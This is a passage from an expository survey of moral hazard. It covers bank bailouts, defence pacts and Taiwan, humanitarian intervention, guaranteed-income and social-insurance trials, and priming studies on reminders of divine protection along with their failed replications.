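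Freixas (1999), in *Optimal Bail-Out, Conditionality and Creative Ambiguity*, examined whether deliberate uncertainty about rescues makes economic sense. In his model, a central bank weighs the damage from a bank's failure against the cost of a rescue, which includes letting banks borrow too cheaply because lenders expect rescues. If the failure would do enough damage, the central bank should always step in. Among other banks, it should consider only those with the right amount of uninsured debt and rescue them at random, with a set probability. Never rescuing any bank almost always does worse.

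Choosing at random whether to rescue a bank works only if the central bank can commit to the result. Otherwise, Freixas found, it will compare the costs of rescue and failure once a bank is in trouble, and banks will predict its decision. Sylvester Eijffinger and Rob Nijskens reached a similar conclusion from another model, in which ambiguity reduces the central bank's tendency to save weak banks but doesn't eliminate it.

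It is also easy to mistake the effect of refusing some rescues for the effect of keeping the odds secret. In the example, a government that announced a 50% chance of rescue and kept to it would deter the bet just as well as one that said nothing and rescued half the banks. If the government says nothing, bankers' guesses will vary. If ten bankers' guesses ran from 5% to 95% in steps of 10 points, the average would be 50%, but four bankers would put the chance above 60% and make the bet. Ambiguity does better when the true chance of rescue is high, because some bankers will then underestimate it.

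Ambiguity can also cause a bank run like the one in the last section, because the uncertainty that discourages bankers from gambling also gives depositors a reason to withdraw their money.

### When a clear promise makes banks safer

Tito Cordella and Eduardo Levy Yeyati argued in *Bank Bailouts: Moral Hazard vs. Value Effect* (2003) that a central bank can reduce risk by openly promising to rescue banks, but only from shocks they didn't cause. Their argument depends on owners being careful with a bank that is likely to survive.

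An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a national crisis happens in one year out of five and destroys any bank that nobody rescues. A careful bank earns 10 a year and can fail only in a crisis. A bank that gambles earns 15 a year but also has a 10% chance each year of ruining itself. The table shows the total each can expect to earn before it closes, ignoring interest.

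| What the government promises | Careful bank | Gambling bank |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | 54 |
| To save banks from half of national crises | 100 | 79 |
| To save banks from half of all failures | 100 | 107 |

With no promise, the bank gambles because a crisis will probably destroy it before long. The promise limited to crises doubles the value of being careful. The general promise does the same for a careful bank, but it also protects a gambling bank from its own mistakes, so gambling is again the better choice. A study that compared only "protection" with "no protection" could find that protection makes the bank careful or that it doesn't, depending on which promise the government had made.

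The rescuer must be able to tell a national crisis from a bank's own mistake, which is hard when many banks make the same mistake at once. If they all lend against the same overpriced houses, their joint failure is a national crisis. The American banks approved for aid in 2008 seem to have increased mainly risks that depend on the whole economy, as Duchin and Sosyura would expect of banks that hoped to be rescued in a national crisis.

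In *Uncertainty as Commitment* (2016), Jaromir Nosal and Guillermo Ordoñez model a government that is unsure how widespread a banking crisis is. It wants to rescue banks in a general crisis but not a bank that has failed alone. When the first bank gets into trouble, the government doesn't yet know which it is facing, so it waits, and that bank may fail in the meantime. Each bank therefore tries to take less risk than its rivals so that it won't be the weakest. The government doesn't have to feign uncertainty or choose at random whether to step in, because its uncertainty is real. A better-informed government would lose this reason to wait.

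The two models can both be right, because they assume governments with different abilities. Cordella and Levy Yeyati assume a government that can recognise the cause of a failure and keep its word, while Nosal and Ordoñez assume one that can do neither at first. White and Walther give a further reason to prefer rules when a bank's creditors have to share its losses. A regulator free to choose may be too lenient, because harsh treatment would suggest that it had undisclosed bad news about the bank and might cause a run.

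### Continental Illinois and Lehman Brothers

In 1982 a small Oklahoma bank called Penn Square failed, and the American deposit insurer let the bank's uninsured depositors take losses. Continental Illinois, one of the country's largest banks, had bought about $1 billion of Penn Square's loans. When depositors began to flee Continental in May 1984, the insurer promised to protect all of them, including those with deposits far above the $100,000 insurance limit. It replaced Continental's senior managers, and the shareholders lost almost everything.

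That September, the official who supervised national banks indicated to Congress that the government would not let the eleven largest ones fail. Maureen O'Hara and Wayne Shaw (1990) found that the share prices of the banks that newspapers then named rose by about 1.3% on average, while those of other banks fell. Investors had evidently concluded that the named banks were more likely to be rescued than the others. A bank outside the list could have concluded from the same case that it would not be rescued, so the table above oversimplifies by counting every rescue equally.

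In March 2008 the Federal Reserve lent about $29 billion to help another bank buy Bear Stearns, a failing investment bank. Many people concluded that the government would also save Lehman Brothers, which was larger. It didn't, and Lehman went bankrupt on 15 September. Officials said they had no legal power to lend to a firm with so little good collateral, but the economist Laurence Ball later examined the records and concluded that they could have.

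If the government refused to rescue Lehman to teach banks a lesson, it did not keep refusing for long. The day after the bankruptcy, the Federal Reserve agreed to lend $85 billion to the insurer AIG. A money-market fund that held Lehman's debt could no longer repay its investors in full, investors rushed to withdraw from other funds, and by the end of the week the Treasury was guaranteeing such funds. The bank aid that Duchin and Sosyura studied followed in October. Lehman's creditors had known that a rescue was uncertain, but this had not made them careful enough. After they guessed wrong, the government decided that refusing more rescues would do too much damage.

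### Defence pacts

Like a guarantee to a bank, an ally's promise of military help may encourage risk-taking, in this case by leading the protected country to pick fights. Unlike deposit insurance, it may also deter attackers. A pact can therefore make a country safer even if the country becomes bolder, as long as its enemies become more cautious.

Ashley Leeds (2003) studied disputes between 1816 and 1944 and found that states were less likely to become targets if allies had promised to defend them. Jesse Johnson and Leeds (2011) extended the period to 2001 and found the same, with no sign that states in defence pacts were more likely to attack others. Michael Kenwick and colleagues (2015) dispute that such pacts deter attacks, at least for the time before nuclear weapons. States choose their allies, which complicates all these comparisons. Countries in danger look for protectors, so pacts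 appear less effective than they are. Protectors also avoid troublemakers, which can hide any tendency of pacts to embolden states.

Averages may also hide the effect of an unusual promise. In July 1914 Germany assured Austria-Hungary of its support whatever Austria did about Serbia, and within a month Austria had declared war on Serbia. German leaders also urged Austria to act quickly, so they were hardly victims of its recklessness. Brett Benson argues in *Constructing International Security* (2012) that protectors can limit the danger of emboldening an ally by writing pacts that promise help only if the ally did not provoke the attack, or that leave some doubt about whether help will come. Most modern defence pacts apply only if someone attacks the ally, which may be why studies find so little emboldening.

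Michael Beckley (2015) examined 188 militarised disputes involving the United States between 1948 and 2010 and found five in which alliances had arguably dragged the country into conflict, including Vietnam and two crises over Taiwan. Even in those cases American leaders had other reasons to act, and in other disputes they often restrained their allies or avoided helping them. This is good evidence that a strong protector can keep control of its commitments, but weaker evidence about how the allies behave, because they might take risks that never grow into an American dispute.

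Protected countries may also become passive and let someone else pay for their defence. European members of NATO spent less on their armed forces after the Cold War. In 2025, with war in Ukraine and doubts about American support, the alliance set a target of 5% of national income by 2035. But the threat from Russia also fell and then rose, so spending might have changed in much the same way without an American guarantee.

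### Taiwan

The United States ended its defence treaty with Taiwan in 1980. The Taiwan Relations Act of 1979 provides for arms sales and says that America will maintain the capacity to resist an attack on the island, but it doesn't commit America to using it. American leaders want this ambiguity to make China think that they might fight, and to make Taiwan doubt it enough not to declare formal independence.

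Suppose China would attack only if it put the chance of American intervention below 30%, and Taiwan would risk declaring independence only if it put the chance above 80%. If both estimates fall between those invented figures, neither government acts. Ambiguity may therefore suit Taiwan better than it suits banks, because the United States has to deter China without making Taiwan overconfident, and it can't easily do that by announcing a 55% chance of going to war.

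President Biden said several times that America would defend Taiwan, and each time his officials said that policy had not changed. President Trump has declined to say what he would do. His National Security Strategy of December 2025 kept the established public position, which opposes any one-sided change to the status quo. In January 2026 he told the *New York Times* that what China's leader did about Taiwan was "up to him", but that he would be very unhappy about an attack. American policy was still ambiguous in 2026, but Biden's statements gave people reason to think intervention much more likely than Trump's did.

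Richard Haass and David Sacks argued in 2020 that China had grown too strong for ambiguity to deter it, and that America should say explicitly that it would respond to an attack on Taiwan. Opponents fear that an explicit promise would provoke China or embolden Taiwan. So far China has not invaded and Taiwan has not declared independence, but this is one case with many possible explanations. Most Taiwanese tell pollsters that they prefer some form of the status quo, and they would have good reason to fear a war even with America on their side.

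### Rebels who hope for rescue

In *The Moral Hazard of Humanitarian Intervention* (2008), Alan Kuperman argues that the prospect of foreign help encourages weak groups to rebel even though they know the state will retaliate against their own people, because they hope the killing will bring outsiders in. Partly from interviews with leaders in Bosnia and Kosovo, he concludes that some of them expected or sought intervention when they chose to fight. In Kosovo, guerrillas attacked Serbian police, Serbian forces took revenge on Albanian civilians, and NATO began bombing in March 1999.

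If Kuperman is right, a promise to protect civilians can cause some of the massacres it is meant to prevent. This can happen even when rebels think help is unlikely. A group with almost no chance of winning alone might fight for a 20% chance of rescue, especially if its leaders expect the deaths to fall mostly on others.

His critics doubt that this happens often. Jon Western has argued that Kuperman understates what people in Bosnia and Kosovo already faced from the Serbian leadership, which gave them reasons to resist with or without foreign help. Kosovo's Albanians had followed a policy of non-violence for most of the 1990s and gained little from it. Alex Bellamy and Paul Williams (2012) point out that rebellions did not become more common as governments accepted a "responsibility to protect" people from atrocities. Outsiders have also failed to intervene in many massacres, so a rebel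 who studied the record would have little reason to count on them. Intervention did eventually come in Kuperman's two main cases, so they are a poor guide to how often the hope of it starts a war.

Using a mathematical model, Andrew Kydd and Scott Straus (2013) found that the threat of intervention can reduce atrocities overall even if it makes rebels bolder, because it also makes governments more reluctant to kill. The effect depends heavily on whether the outsiders simply take the rebels' side. Kuperman would keep intervention but refuse to help armed rebels unless the state's response was grossly disproportionate. He would also give more support to peaceful movements, so that a group in danger had less to gain from starting a war.

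## Trials of guaranteed income and records of social insurance

Banks and rebels may gamble when they expect a rescue, but the usual fear about people with a guaranteed income is that they will become passive and stop working. Economists also expect them to work less, because people with more money can afford more free time, which most people like. This is called the income effect, and it involves no carelessness. Many benefits also shrink as the recipient earns more, which reduces the gain from working.

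Suppose the state guarantees a woman €1,000 a month and takes back 50 cents for every euro she earns. A job paying €800 would leave her with €1,400, so she would gain only €400 by taking it. If she could keep the whole €1,000, she would gain €800 from the same job. She might turn it down in either case, but in the second only because she needs the money less.

### Trials in four countries

| Trial | Payment | Recipients | Comparison group | Change in work |
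|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four US negative income tax experiments, 1968–82 | Roughly 50–140% of the poverty line, falling as earnings rose, mostly for 3–5 years | Low-income families (about 8,700 participants, including the comparison group) | Similar families with no guarantee | Per year, about 2 fewer weeks of full-time work for husbands, 3 for wives and single mothers, 4 for young people |
| Finland, 2017–18 | €560 a month for 2 years | 2,000 unemployed people | About 173,000 others on the same benefit | None in the first year, about 6 more days in the second |
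| OpenResearch, US, 2020–23 | $1,000 a month for 3 years | 1,000 low-income adults | 2,000 adults who got $50 a month | Employment down 4.1 points, hours down 1–2 a week |
| Germany, 2021–24 | €1,200 a month for 3 years | 122 adults | 1,580 adults who got no payments | No significant change |
| GiveDirectly, Kenya | About $0.75 a day per adult for 12 years | 44 villages | 100 villages | No overall change after about 2 years |

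A negative income tax works like the first arrangement in the example, so the American experiments combined the income effect with a weaker reward for working. The reductions in the table are estimates from the economist Philip Robins's 1985 comparison of the four experiments. Husbands worked about 5% less and wives about a fifth less, far short of a general withdrawal from work. Families also received more if they reported lower earnings, and when David Greenberg and his colleagues checked reports from two of the experiments against official records, they found that some families had under-reported. The true reductions in work were therefore probably smaller.

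In Finland the €560 roughly matched the basic unemployment benefit after tax. Recipients who stayed at home were no richer than before, but they no longer had to look for work, and they kept the money if they found a job. They didn't work less, which is evidence against the idea that people work only because officials make them. The much larger reward for working also had little effect in the first year. The six extra days of work in the second year are hard to interpret, because the government tightened the rules for unemployed people in 2018, and this affected the comparison group more.

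The OpenResearch trial is the best evidence that security reduces work. In *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) studied people aged 21 to 40 in Texas and Illinois whose household income averaged about $29,900. Recipients got $1,000 a month, which raised household income by 40%, and kept the payment whatever they earned. Their own earnings fell by about $1,800 a year compared with the control group, and they and their partners cut their hours by about the same amount. Households earned about 28 cents less for each dollar of the payment, but they also gained some free time.

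Vivalt and colleagues kept in touch with 96% of participants and also used employers' reports to the state. Employment fell by 6.6 percentage points in those reports but by only 2.3 in participants' own answers. Trials that rely only on surveys may therefore miss part of the effect. The table gives an estimate that combines both sources.

Most of the recent American trials rely on surveys. Corinth and Mayhew (2026), in *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots*, counted 122 pilots between 2017 and 2025, of which 30 randomly assigned the money and reported on employment. On average, these 30 raised employment by 0.8 percentage points, but the four with at least 500 recipients lowered it by 3.2 points. Half of the 30 had 151 or fewer recipients, and in a typical trial more than a third of participants dropped out. The larger trials are less subject to chance, but the largest, in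 Los Angeles, lost 55% of its original sample.

The German trial was also small. *Basic Income and Labor Supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2025) found no effect on whether people had a job, a slight shift towards part-time work that could be due to chance, and a small increase in training. The recipients were working people aged 21 to 40, according to the Frankfurt School, one of the institutions involved. If 90% of them would have had jobs anyway, chance alone could have moved the employment rate of 122 people by 5 to 6 points either way. The result rules out a mass exit from work but is consistent with a 4-point fall like the one in the American trial.

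### Two years of support or twelve

The Kenyan trial is close to a fair test of how people behave when they expect lasting protection. J-PAL's *The Effects of a Universal Basic Income during the Covid-19 Pandemic* describes how researchers randomly divided 295 villages into four groups. Adults in the first group received payments for 12 years, those in the second received the same payments for two years, those in the third received a lump sum worth about two years of payments, and those in the fourth received nothing.

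Banerjee, Faye and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Basic Income*, surveyed the villages just before the two-year payments ended. By then adults in all three paid groups had received about the same amount, but only the 12-year group expected more. Neither the 12-year group nor the two-year group changed its total working hours, although the 12-year group should have worked less than the other if the prospect of lasting support made people passive. People in the 12-year villages moved from wage labour on farms to working for themselves. The number of non-farm businesses in those villages rose by 25%, and their profits nearly doubled.

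Businesses grew less in the two-year villages, though the difference could be chance. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that people who expect many more payments can save up for a large purchase, such as a shop's first stock, and can afford to risk losing that money. Since the lump sum worked at least as well, a lack of capital was probably holding many of these people back. Two of the researchers are unpaid directors of GiveDirectly, the charity that made the payments.

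Depression fell in all three paid groups. But people in the 12-year villages also felt less in control of their own lives than people in the unpaid villages did, a result the researchers found puzzling. They seem to have felt more dependent without becoming less active. (Whether people who feel less in control trust powerful protectors more, or whether state welfare can take the place of religion, is a separate question.)

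Other poorer countries have had results similar to Kenya's. Knight (2026), in *U.S. National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) publishes meta-analisis*, quotes a review of 72 cash programmes in low- and middle-income countries, which found that recipients worked more on average. Where people can't borrow, cash may pay for the tools or stock they need for work. The Americans in the OpenResearch trial reported no significant fall in the obstacles that kept them from working, so they may have had less need of cash for this purpose.

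### Alaska's dividend and lottery winners

Since 1982 Alaska has paid nearly every resident, including children, a yearly dividend from its oil wealth. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu (2022) compared Alaska with a weighted mix of similar states. Employment did not fall, but part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. They think some people cut back on work, while the money spent in local shops and restaurants created jobs for others. The dividend is permanent and universal, but in 2019 it was only $1,606, too little to live on.

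Lottery winners can receive enough to live on for decades. Guido Imbens, Donald Rubin and Bruce Sacerdote (2001) estimated that winners in Massachusetts earned about 11 cents less for each dollar of prize money they received in a year. Using American tax records, Mikhail Golosov and his colleagues (2024) estimated that household earnings fell by about 50 cents per dollar. About half of that response came from people who stopped working, and richer households cut back more than poorer ones. Both per-dollar estimates depend on how researchers spread a large prize over the winner's remaining years. In Sweden, David Cesarini and his colleagues (2017) found a modest fall in earnings that began at once and lasted.

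Lottery players may differ from people who don't play, but comparing winners with other players reduces this problem. The results make it likely that permanent security on a large scale would noticeably reduce paid work, though they fit less well with the idea that nearly everyone would stop working for pay.

### What people did with the time

A cook who drops her Friday shift to see friends works fewer hours, but she has hardly become passive. Knowing how people use the hours they no longer work helps in judging whether they have become passive.

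Participants in the OpenResearch trial filled in time diaries on a phone app, and the recipients mainly used their extra time for leisure. Vivalt and colleagues could rule out even small increases in time spent on childcare, exercise, looking for work or self-improvement. Employed recipients did not have better jobs than employed people in the control group. Recipients were also no more likely to have gained a degree, although those in their twenties may have studied slightly more. These results give little support to the hope that security would lead people to retrain or find work that suited them better.

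Other results are evidence against passivity. Recipients became more willing to take financial risks, and more of them moved to a different local job market. Krause, Rhodes and colleagues (2025) found in *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Parenting and Children* that parents who got the money reported supervising their children more closely. According to a summary on the web page *New Research*, a companion paper also found some evidence that recipients came to see work as more important.

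Recipients in the German trial gave about 8% of the money to charity or to friends and relatives (Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, *Pilotprojekt Grundeinkommen*, 2025). They also felt more autonomous, according to a second paper by the same team, *Cash Transfers, Mental Health and Agency*. In Iowa, 110 people received $500 a month for two years. The money did not give them new goals, but they felt more able to pursue the ones they had, according to Iowa Public Radio's *Iowa basic income program generates an outcome not found in other states* (2026). The researchers had not seen this rise in hope in their other trials, so it may be chance. The findings on autonomy and hope are also based on reported feelings, and the Kenyan trial shows that people's sense of control and their behaviour can move in different directions.

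### Why unemployment benefits lengthen job searches

People with more generous unemployment benefits usually take longer to find work. Economists traditionally blamed moral hazard, because someone who loses her benefit when she takes a job gains less by taking it. But she may also take longer because the benefit, like savings, lets her pay the rent while she looks for a suitable job.

Raj Chetty separated the two reasons in *Moral Hazard versus Liquidity and Optimal Unemployment Insurance* (2008). In his model a person searches harder the more she stands to gain by finding work. If s is her search effort, b her benefit, w the wage she would earn, and A cash that she keeps whether or not she finds a job, then:

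∂s/∂b = ∂s/∂A − ∂s/∂w

The left side is the effect of a slightly higher benefit on her search. The first term on the right is the liquidity effect, the effect of simply having more money. The second is the moral hazard effect. Losing a euro of benefit when she starts work affects her choice in the same way as earning a euro less.

Suppose she can spend €100 a day when employed and €40 when unemployed, and an extra euro is worth 1/100 to her when employed and 1/40 when unemployed. A euro of unemployment benefit then makes finding work less attractive by 0.025. A euro paid whether or not she works would make it less attractive by 0.015, because she needs money more when she has no job. The liquidity effect is therefore 60% of the total. If she had savings and could spend €80 a day while unemployed, the total effect would be half as large, and liquidity would account for 20% of it.

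Chetty's estimate for the United States was also about 60%. Higher benefits lengthened unemployment mainly in households with little money to fall back on. Severance pay lengthened it in those households too, although people keep severance pay when they find a job. Workers who receive severance pay may differ from those who don't, and Chetty could adjust only for observable differences.

Austrian law provided a cleaner comparison, because workers became entitled to severance pay after three years in a job. David Card, Chetty and Andrea Weber (2007) compared people who lost their jobs just before and just after that point. A payment worth two months' earnings lowered the rate at which people found work by 8 to 12%, but those who searched longer did not find noticeably better jobs. Recipients in the OpenResearch trial also took longer to find work without finding better jobs. They were out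 of work for an average of 0.8 months longer than the control group, whose average was 7.8 months.

The extra weeks may still have been worthwhile, since people could avoid selling their car or borrowing at high interest. If more than half of the increase in search time comes from people being able to afford it, treating all of it as moral hazard would exaggerate the harm that protection does.

### Disability insurance

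The largest fall in work comes from American disability insurance, which pays people whom officials judge unable to do substantial work. Nicole Maestas, Kathleen Mullen and Alexander Strand (2013) compared applicants who got stricter examiners with those who got more lenient ones, since applicants can't choose their examiner. For about 23% of applicants, the decision depended on which examiner they got. If these people had not received benefits, their employment rate would have been 28 percentage points higher. The difference ranged from zero among those with the most severe impairments to about 50 points among those with the mildest.

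So a secure income did lead many people who could have worked to stay out of work. But they would have lost the benefit if they had earned more than a modest amount for long, so they had to choose between security and a job. Participants in income trials don't face this choice. Gelber, Moore and Strand (2017) found that an extra dollar of disability benefit reduced recipients' earnings by about 20 cents, which suggests that the income itself also plays an important part. A guardian that helped people only while they were helpless would give them the same reason to stay that way, but it could avoid this part of the problem by helping everybody.

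### Security and new businesses

The French reform that Hombert and colleagues studied encouraged unemployed people to start companies by letting them keep a claim to benefits. A Canadian reform protected employees instead, by allowing women who had given birth to return to their old jobs after up to a year. Joshua Gottlieb, Richard Townsend and Ting Xu (2022) compared women who gave birth before and after the reform took effect, and found that the longer guarantee increased the share who became entrepreneurs by 1.9 percentage points. Many of their firms hired staff. The effect was strongest among women with more education and money, who may have had better ideas, or at least the means to try them.

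Recipients in the OpenResearch trial were also more interested in starting a business, but Vivalt and colleagues found no significant increase in the number who did. An increase of up to 2.5 points is still possible, so this doesn't contradict the Canadian result. The businesses people started were small, such as a vending machine in a block of flats. In France, Canada, the United States and Kenya, as with James Hedlund's drivers, motive and opportunity both seem to have mattered. Security helped most when fear of losing everything or lack of capital held people back.

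### Does support create lasting dependency?

If protection weakens people's skills or habits, they should work less even after it ends. David Price and Jae Song tested this by tracing families from the Seattle and Denver negative income tax experiment about four decades later. Adults who had received the payments for three or five years later earned about $1,800 a year less than the comparison group. Most of the gap arose between ages 50 and 60, so many may have retired earlier. Their children showed no significant effects. This is evidence of a lasting change in the parents, though retiring early is different from losing the ability to cope.

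In the OpenResearch trial, the fall in work grew during the programme, as one would expect if people were gradually withdrawing from work. But recipients looked harder for work in the final year, and after the payments stopped, the employment gap between them and the control group shrank and was no longer statistically significant. The follow-up is short, and the remaining gap could still be real.

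Evidence on children who grow up with support is mixed. Since 1996 a casino in North Carolina has shared its profits with every member of the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians. Randall Akee and his colleagues (2010) found that parents who received about $4,000 a year worked no less, and that children in the poorest families completed about an extra year of school. In Norway, Gordon Dahl, Andreas Kostøl and Magne Mogstad (2014) studied parents who appealed after officials refused them disability benefits. The system assigned judges at random, and some were more lenient than others. When a parent won, the chance that an adult child would also claim disability benefits rose by 6 percentage points over the next five years. The children may have become less inclined to work, or they may have learned from their parents that a claim could succeed.

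The claim that any secure income creates dependency is therefore too broad. The Norwegian and American programmes paid people only if they did little or no work, while the Cherokee families could keep both the money and their jobs.

### From a few years to a lifetime

A payment of $1,000 a month comes to $36,000 over three years and $480,000 over forty. Someone who would retire if the payments lasted forty years may keep her job during a three-year trial, because she will need it when the money stops. Temporary trials may therefore understate the effect of permanent security. They can also overstate it, because if a negative income tax replaces part of the earnings lost to time off for only three years, people have a reason to take their time off during those years.

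The OpenResearch recipients used nearly all of the money as it came, partly to work less, whereas standard theory predicts that they would save about 90% of it for later. The approaching end of the payments therefore seems to have restrained them less than economists would expect. That makes the trial a somewhat better guide to the effects of lasting payments, at least for poorer people, but it doesn't show what they would do if they permanently had enough to live on.

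A trial with a few recipients also leaves the rest of the economy unchanged. In the Kenyan villages, workers from outside seem to have taken over the wage labour that residents gave up. If everyone everywhere had the same security, there would be no outsiders to take over that work. Employers might have to pay more, which would draw some people back to work, and governments might have to raise taxes, which would discourage others. People might also care less about having a job if many of their neighbours had stopped working.

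Mexico's state pension gives some evidence about a payment that is both universal and lasting. *The unintended effects of universalizing social pensions* (2026) found that after the government extended the pension to all older people, employment fell significantly only among the poorest quarter, some of whom lost more in wages than they gained from the pension. These people were near the end of their working lives, so their response may be weak evidence of how a twenty-year-old would plan her life if she never needed to earn. Children in Alaska have grown up with a permanent payment, but they could expect at most a few thousand dollars a year from it and knew they would still need jobs.

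## Laboratory experiments on reminders of divine protection

Income trials offer people a little security for a few years. Many religious believers think they have a far stronger, lifelong protector in God, whom they describe as all-powerful, all-knowing and well disposed towards them. According to Nautilus' *Thinking About God May Encourage Risk-Taking*, about 97% of Americans who believe in the God of the Bible say that God has protected them at some point. Psychologists can study how this belief affects behaviour without settling whether God exists, because people react to the protection they expect.

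Divine protection is only partly like deposit insurance. Believers usually expect God to judge them as well as protect them, and most have seen prayers go unanswered, so few would count on being rescued as confidently as a depositor counts on being repaid.

Religious people are less likely than others to take some risks, such as using drugs and gambling. But their religions often forbid these things and their congregations disapprove of them, so comparing believers with non-believers reveals little about the effect of feeling protected. Researchers can't assign faith at random, so to study that effect they remind randomly chosen people of God.

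### How the reminders work

In a priming experiment, researchers bring an idea to people's minds and then observe whether it changes what they do in an apparently unrelated task. One common method is a word puzzle in which participants make a four-word sentence from each set of five words. A set might contain "cake", "the", "lamp", "divine" and "was", which gives "the cake was divine". Half the participants get some sets that include a religious word such as "divine", and the others get only neutral words. A more direct method is to have people read a paragraph about God or about something else.

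Both methods change only whether people have God in mind when they make a choice, not what they believe. If belief in a protector has made people bolder all their lives, that effect will be equal in both randomly assigned groups, so the experiment won't detect it.

### Skydiving, bright lights and bribery

In *Anticipating divine protection?*, Kupor, Laurin and Levav (2015) reported eight studies, all supporting the idea that reminders of God make people take more risks. Four compared people who had just been reminded of God with people who had not.

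| Measure | Reminded of God | Not reminded |
|---|---|---|
| Stated likelihood of taking 40 different risks (scale of 1 to 5) | 2.61 | 2.32 |
| Stated likelihood of taking a recreational risk of their own within a month (1 to 7) | 3.38 | 2.77 |
| Number of topics about skydiving they chose to read about, out of six | 1.56 | 0.84 |
| Share who chose a task described as a danger to their eyes | 95.5% | 84.3% |

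In the last of these, participants could either look at dark colours or earn an extra 25 cents by looking at very bright ones. The bright colours took two minutes less, but the researchers warned that in extreme cases they could damage people's eyesight. (They were in fact harmless.)

Kupor and her colleagues thought the effect would reverse for immoral risks, because God is also supposed to disapprove of wrongdoing. They ran advertisements on a social network that began with either "God knows what you're missing!" or "You don't know what you're missing!" The version that mentioned God got more clicks when the advertisement was for skydiving, fewer when it was about learning how to bribe, and about the same number when it was for video games. The people in this study didn't know they were being studied, but advertising systems usually choose who sees each advertisement, so the two versions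 may have reached different kinds of people.

A year earlier, Chan, Tong and Tan, in *Taking a leap of faith*, had reported similar results from three studies. They used the balloon game from the bicycle helmet experiment, in which each press adds money but may burst the balloon. Dolan (2014), in *The psychology behind the leap of faith*, reports that students in Singapore took more risks after seeing the word "God" than after seeing words such as "father" or "water". In the third study, students first read a fake scientific article about the game. A reminder of God again made them bolder if the article linked risky play to poor health, but more cautious if it linked risky play to dishonesty over money.

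### Protection or a feeling of control

The two teams explained the boldness differently. Chan and colleagues thought that reminders of God make people feel more in control of their own lives. If so, the experiments would provide little evidence about protectors, since people who trust their own abilities may take more risks even without one. Kupor and colleagues thought that people expected God to keep them safe, and supported this with three further studies.

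In one experiment, people who had read about God rated motorcycling without a helmet, wilderness camping and backcountry skiing as less dangerous, and these lower ratings statistically accounted for most of their greater willingness to try the activities. But the ratings included how well people thought they would cope with an injury, which could reflect confidence in themselves as much as in God.

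In another study, 98 participants answered questions about how much they saw God as a source of support, either before or after answering questions about a risk they were considering. Answering the questions about God first made people more willing to take the risk only if they saw God as a reliable source of safety, and there was no significant effect across the whole sample. We would expect this pattern if protection is what matters, though the sample was small for detecting a difference between kinds of believer.

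In the last study, some participants read about God before everyone played a rigged balloon game. The instructions suggested that the balloon usually burst around the fourth or fifth press, but it always burst after the second, and everyone lost their money. Participants then rated their feelings towards God, including trust, closeness and anger, on a scale where 7 was the warmest. Those who had read about God averaged 4.16, and the others averaged 5.09. When the researchers repeated the study with dentists in place of God, reading about dentists did not change how people felt about their own dentist. Kupor and colleagues concluded that the people reminded of God had expected protection and felt let down.

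The comparison with dentists helps rule out the possibility that people simply blamed whatever was on their minds. But nobody in the study won, and without a group that read about God and kept its money, it is hard to be sure that the loss, rather than the reading alone, caused the cooler feelings.

### Failed replications

Gervais, McKee and Malik (2020), in *Do Religious Primes Increase Risk Taking?*, repeated the first two studies in the table with 1,104 people. They published their methods and planned analysis in advance, and the original researchers agreed that the new survey was faithful to theirs.

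Psychologists often express a difference between two groups as d, the gap between their averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. On the list of 40 risks, d was 0.57 in the original study and 0.14 in the replication, with a margin of error from −0.03 to 0.30. On people's own recreational risks, it was 0.32 in the original and −0.11 in the replication, with a margin from −0.28 to 0.06. Neither replication result was statistically significant, and their average is nearly zero. The team then combined the old and new data for both studies and calculated that the results were about 11 times more likely if reminders had no effect than under a standard assumption about how large a real effect might be.

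Carelessness among participants doesn't seem to explain the failure. The same people showed a well-known error in reasoning about probability as strongly as expected, and the effect was still absent when the analysis included only those who made no mistakes in the word puzzle. Around 60% of participants believed in God, and the reminder had no more effect on them than on the rest.

The original results also look too uniform, since all eight studies found the effect. Even if the effect were real, eight studies that each had a 50% chance of detecting it would all succeed only about once in 256 attempts. Most of the results only just reached statistical significance. Results like these can arise when researchers leave unsuccessful studies or analyses unreported, although there is no proof that this happened here.

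FORRT's *Anticipating Divine Protection?*, a page in an online atlas of replications, lists one other attempt, by a student, which also failed. It adds little. Boyce, Mathur and Frank (2023), in *Eleven years of student replication projects*, explain that students on a ten-week course at Stanford each repeated a published experiment on a small budget, typically with fewer participants than the original. Only about half of the 176 replications succeeded, so a single failure is not surprising. (Another reported effect of thinking about God, greater acceptance of decisions by AI, failed to replicate too, according to FORRT's *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*.)

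The moral side of the theory has also lost support. Kupor and colleagues had cited an experiment in which people who listed the Ten Commandments seemed to cheat less, claiming to have solved 1.45 fewer problems than people who listed books they had read. The Association for Psychological Science's *Replication Project Investigates Effect of Moral Reminders on Cheating Behavior* reports that when several laboratories repeated the experiment, people who listed the commandments claimed to have solved 0.11 more problems than those who listed books.

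### Asking Christians to think about God

Kristin Laurin (one of the original researchers), Cindel White and Chloe Dean argued in 2023 that word puzzles are an ineffective way to remind people of God. This could explain the failed replications, but it also casts doubt on the 2014 and 2015 results, because a method that doesn't work can produce positive findings only by chance or through some other flaw.

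Their new study was a registered report, meaning a journal reviewed the plan before they collected the data. They recruited 631 American Christians and asked each to describe a risk they had considered taking, such as moving house for a new job or climbing a mountain. They then asked one group to "please think about God's influence over what happens in your life" (quoted in Nautilus) while judging how likely they were to take the risk in the next three months. The control group made the same judgment without this instruction.

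Those who thought about God were more willing to take risks (d = 0.28, margin of error 0.12 to 0.44), according to the abstract in Neuroscience News' *Leap of Faith*. The effect is small. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who had thought about God would be more willing about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the instruction made no difference. The result was similar for career, social and recreational risks.

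With an instruction this open, participants might have guessed what the researchers hoped to find and obliged them, which alone could have produced the difference. White therefore asked them to guess the hypothesis, and more than 90% of the guesses had nothing to do with God or religion, so deliberate cooperation is an unlikely explanation. A devout person who hadn't guessed the hypothesis might still give a bolder answer because it seems the faithful thing to say.

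The control group is a greater weakness, because nobody asked its members to think about anything except the risk. Thinking about a loving family or a past success might have raised willingness just as much. "God's influence" also covers more than protection. A woman considering a job in another city may decide that God is calling her there even if she expects the move to be hard. In a pilot study of 264 people, American Christians did expect God to protect them during risky activities, and those who expected it most were the most willing to take risks. But optimistic people might score highly on both questions.

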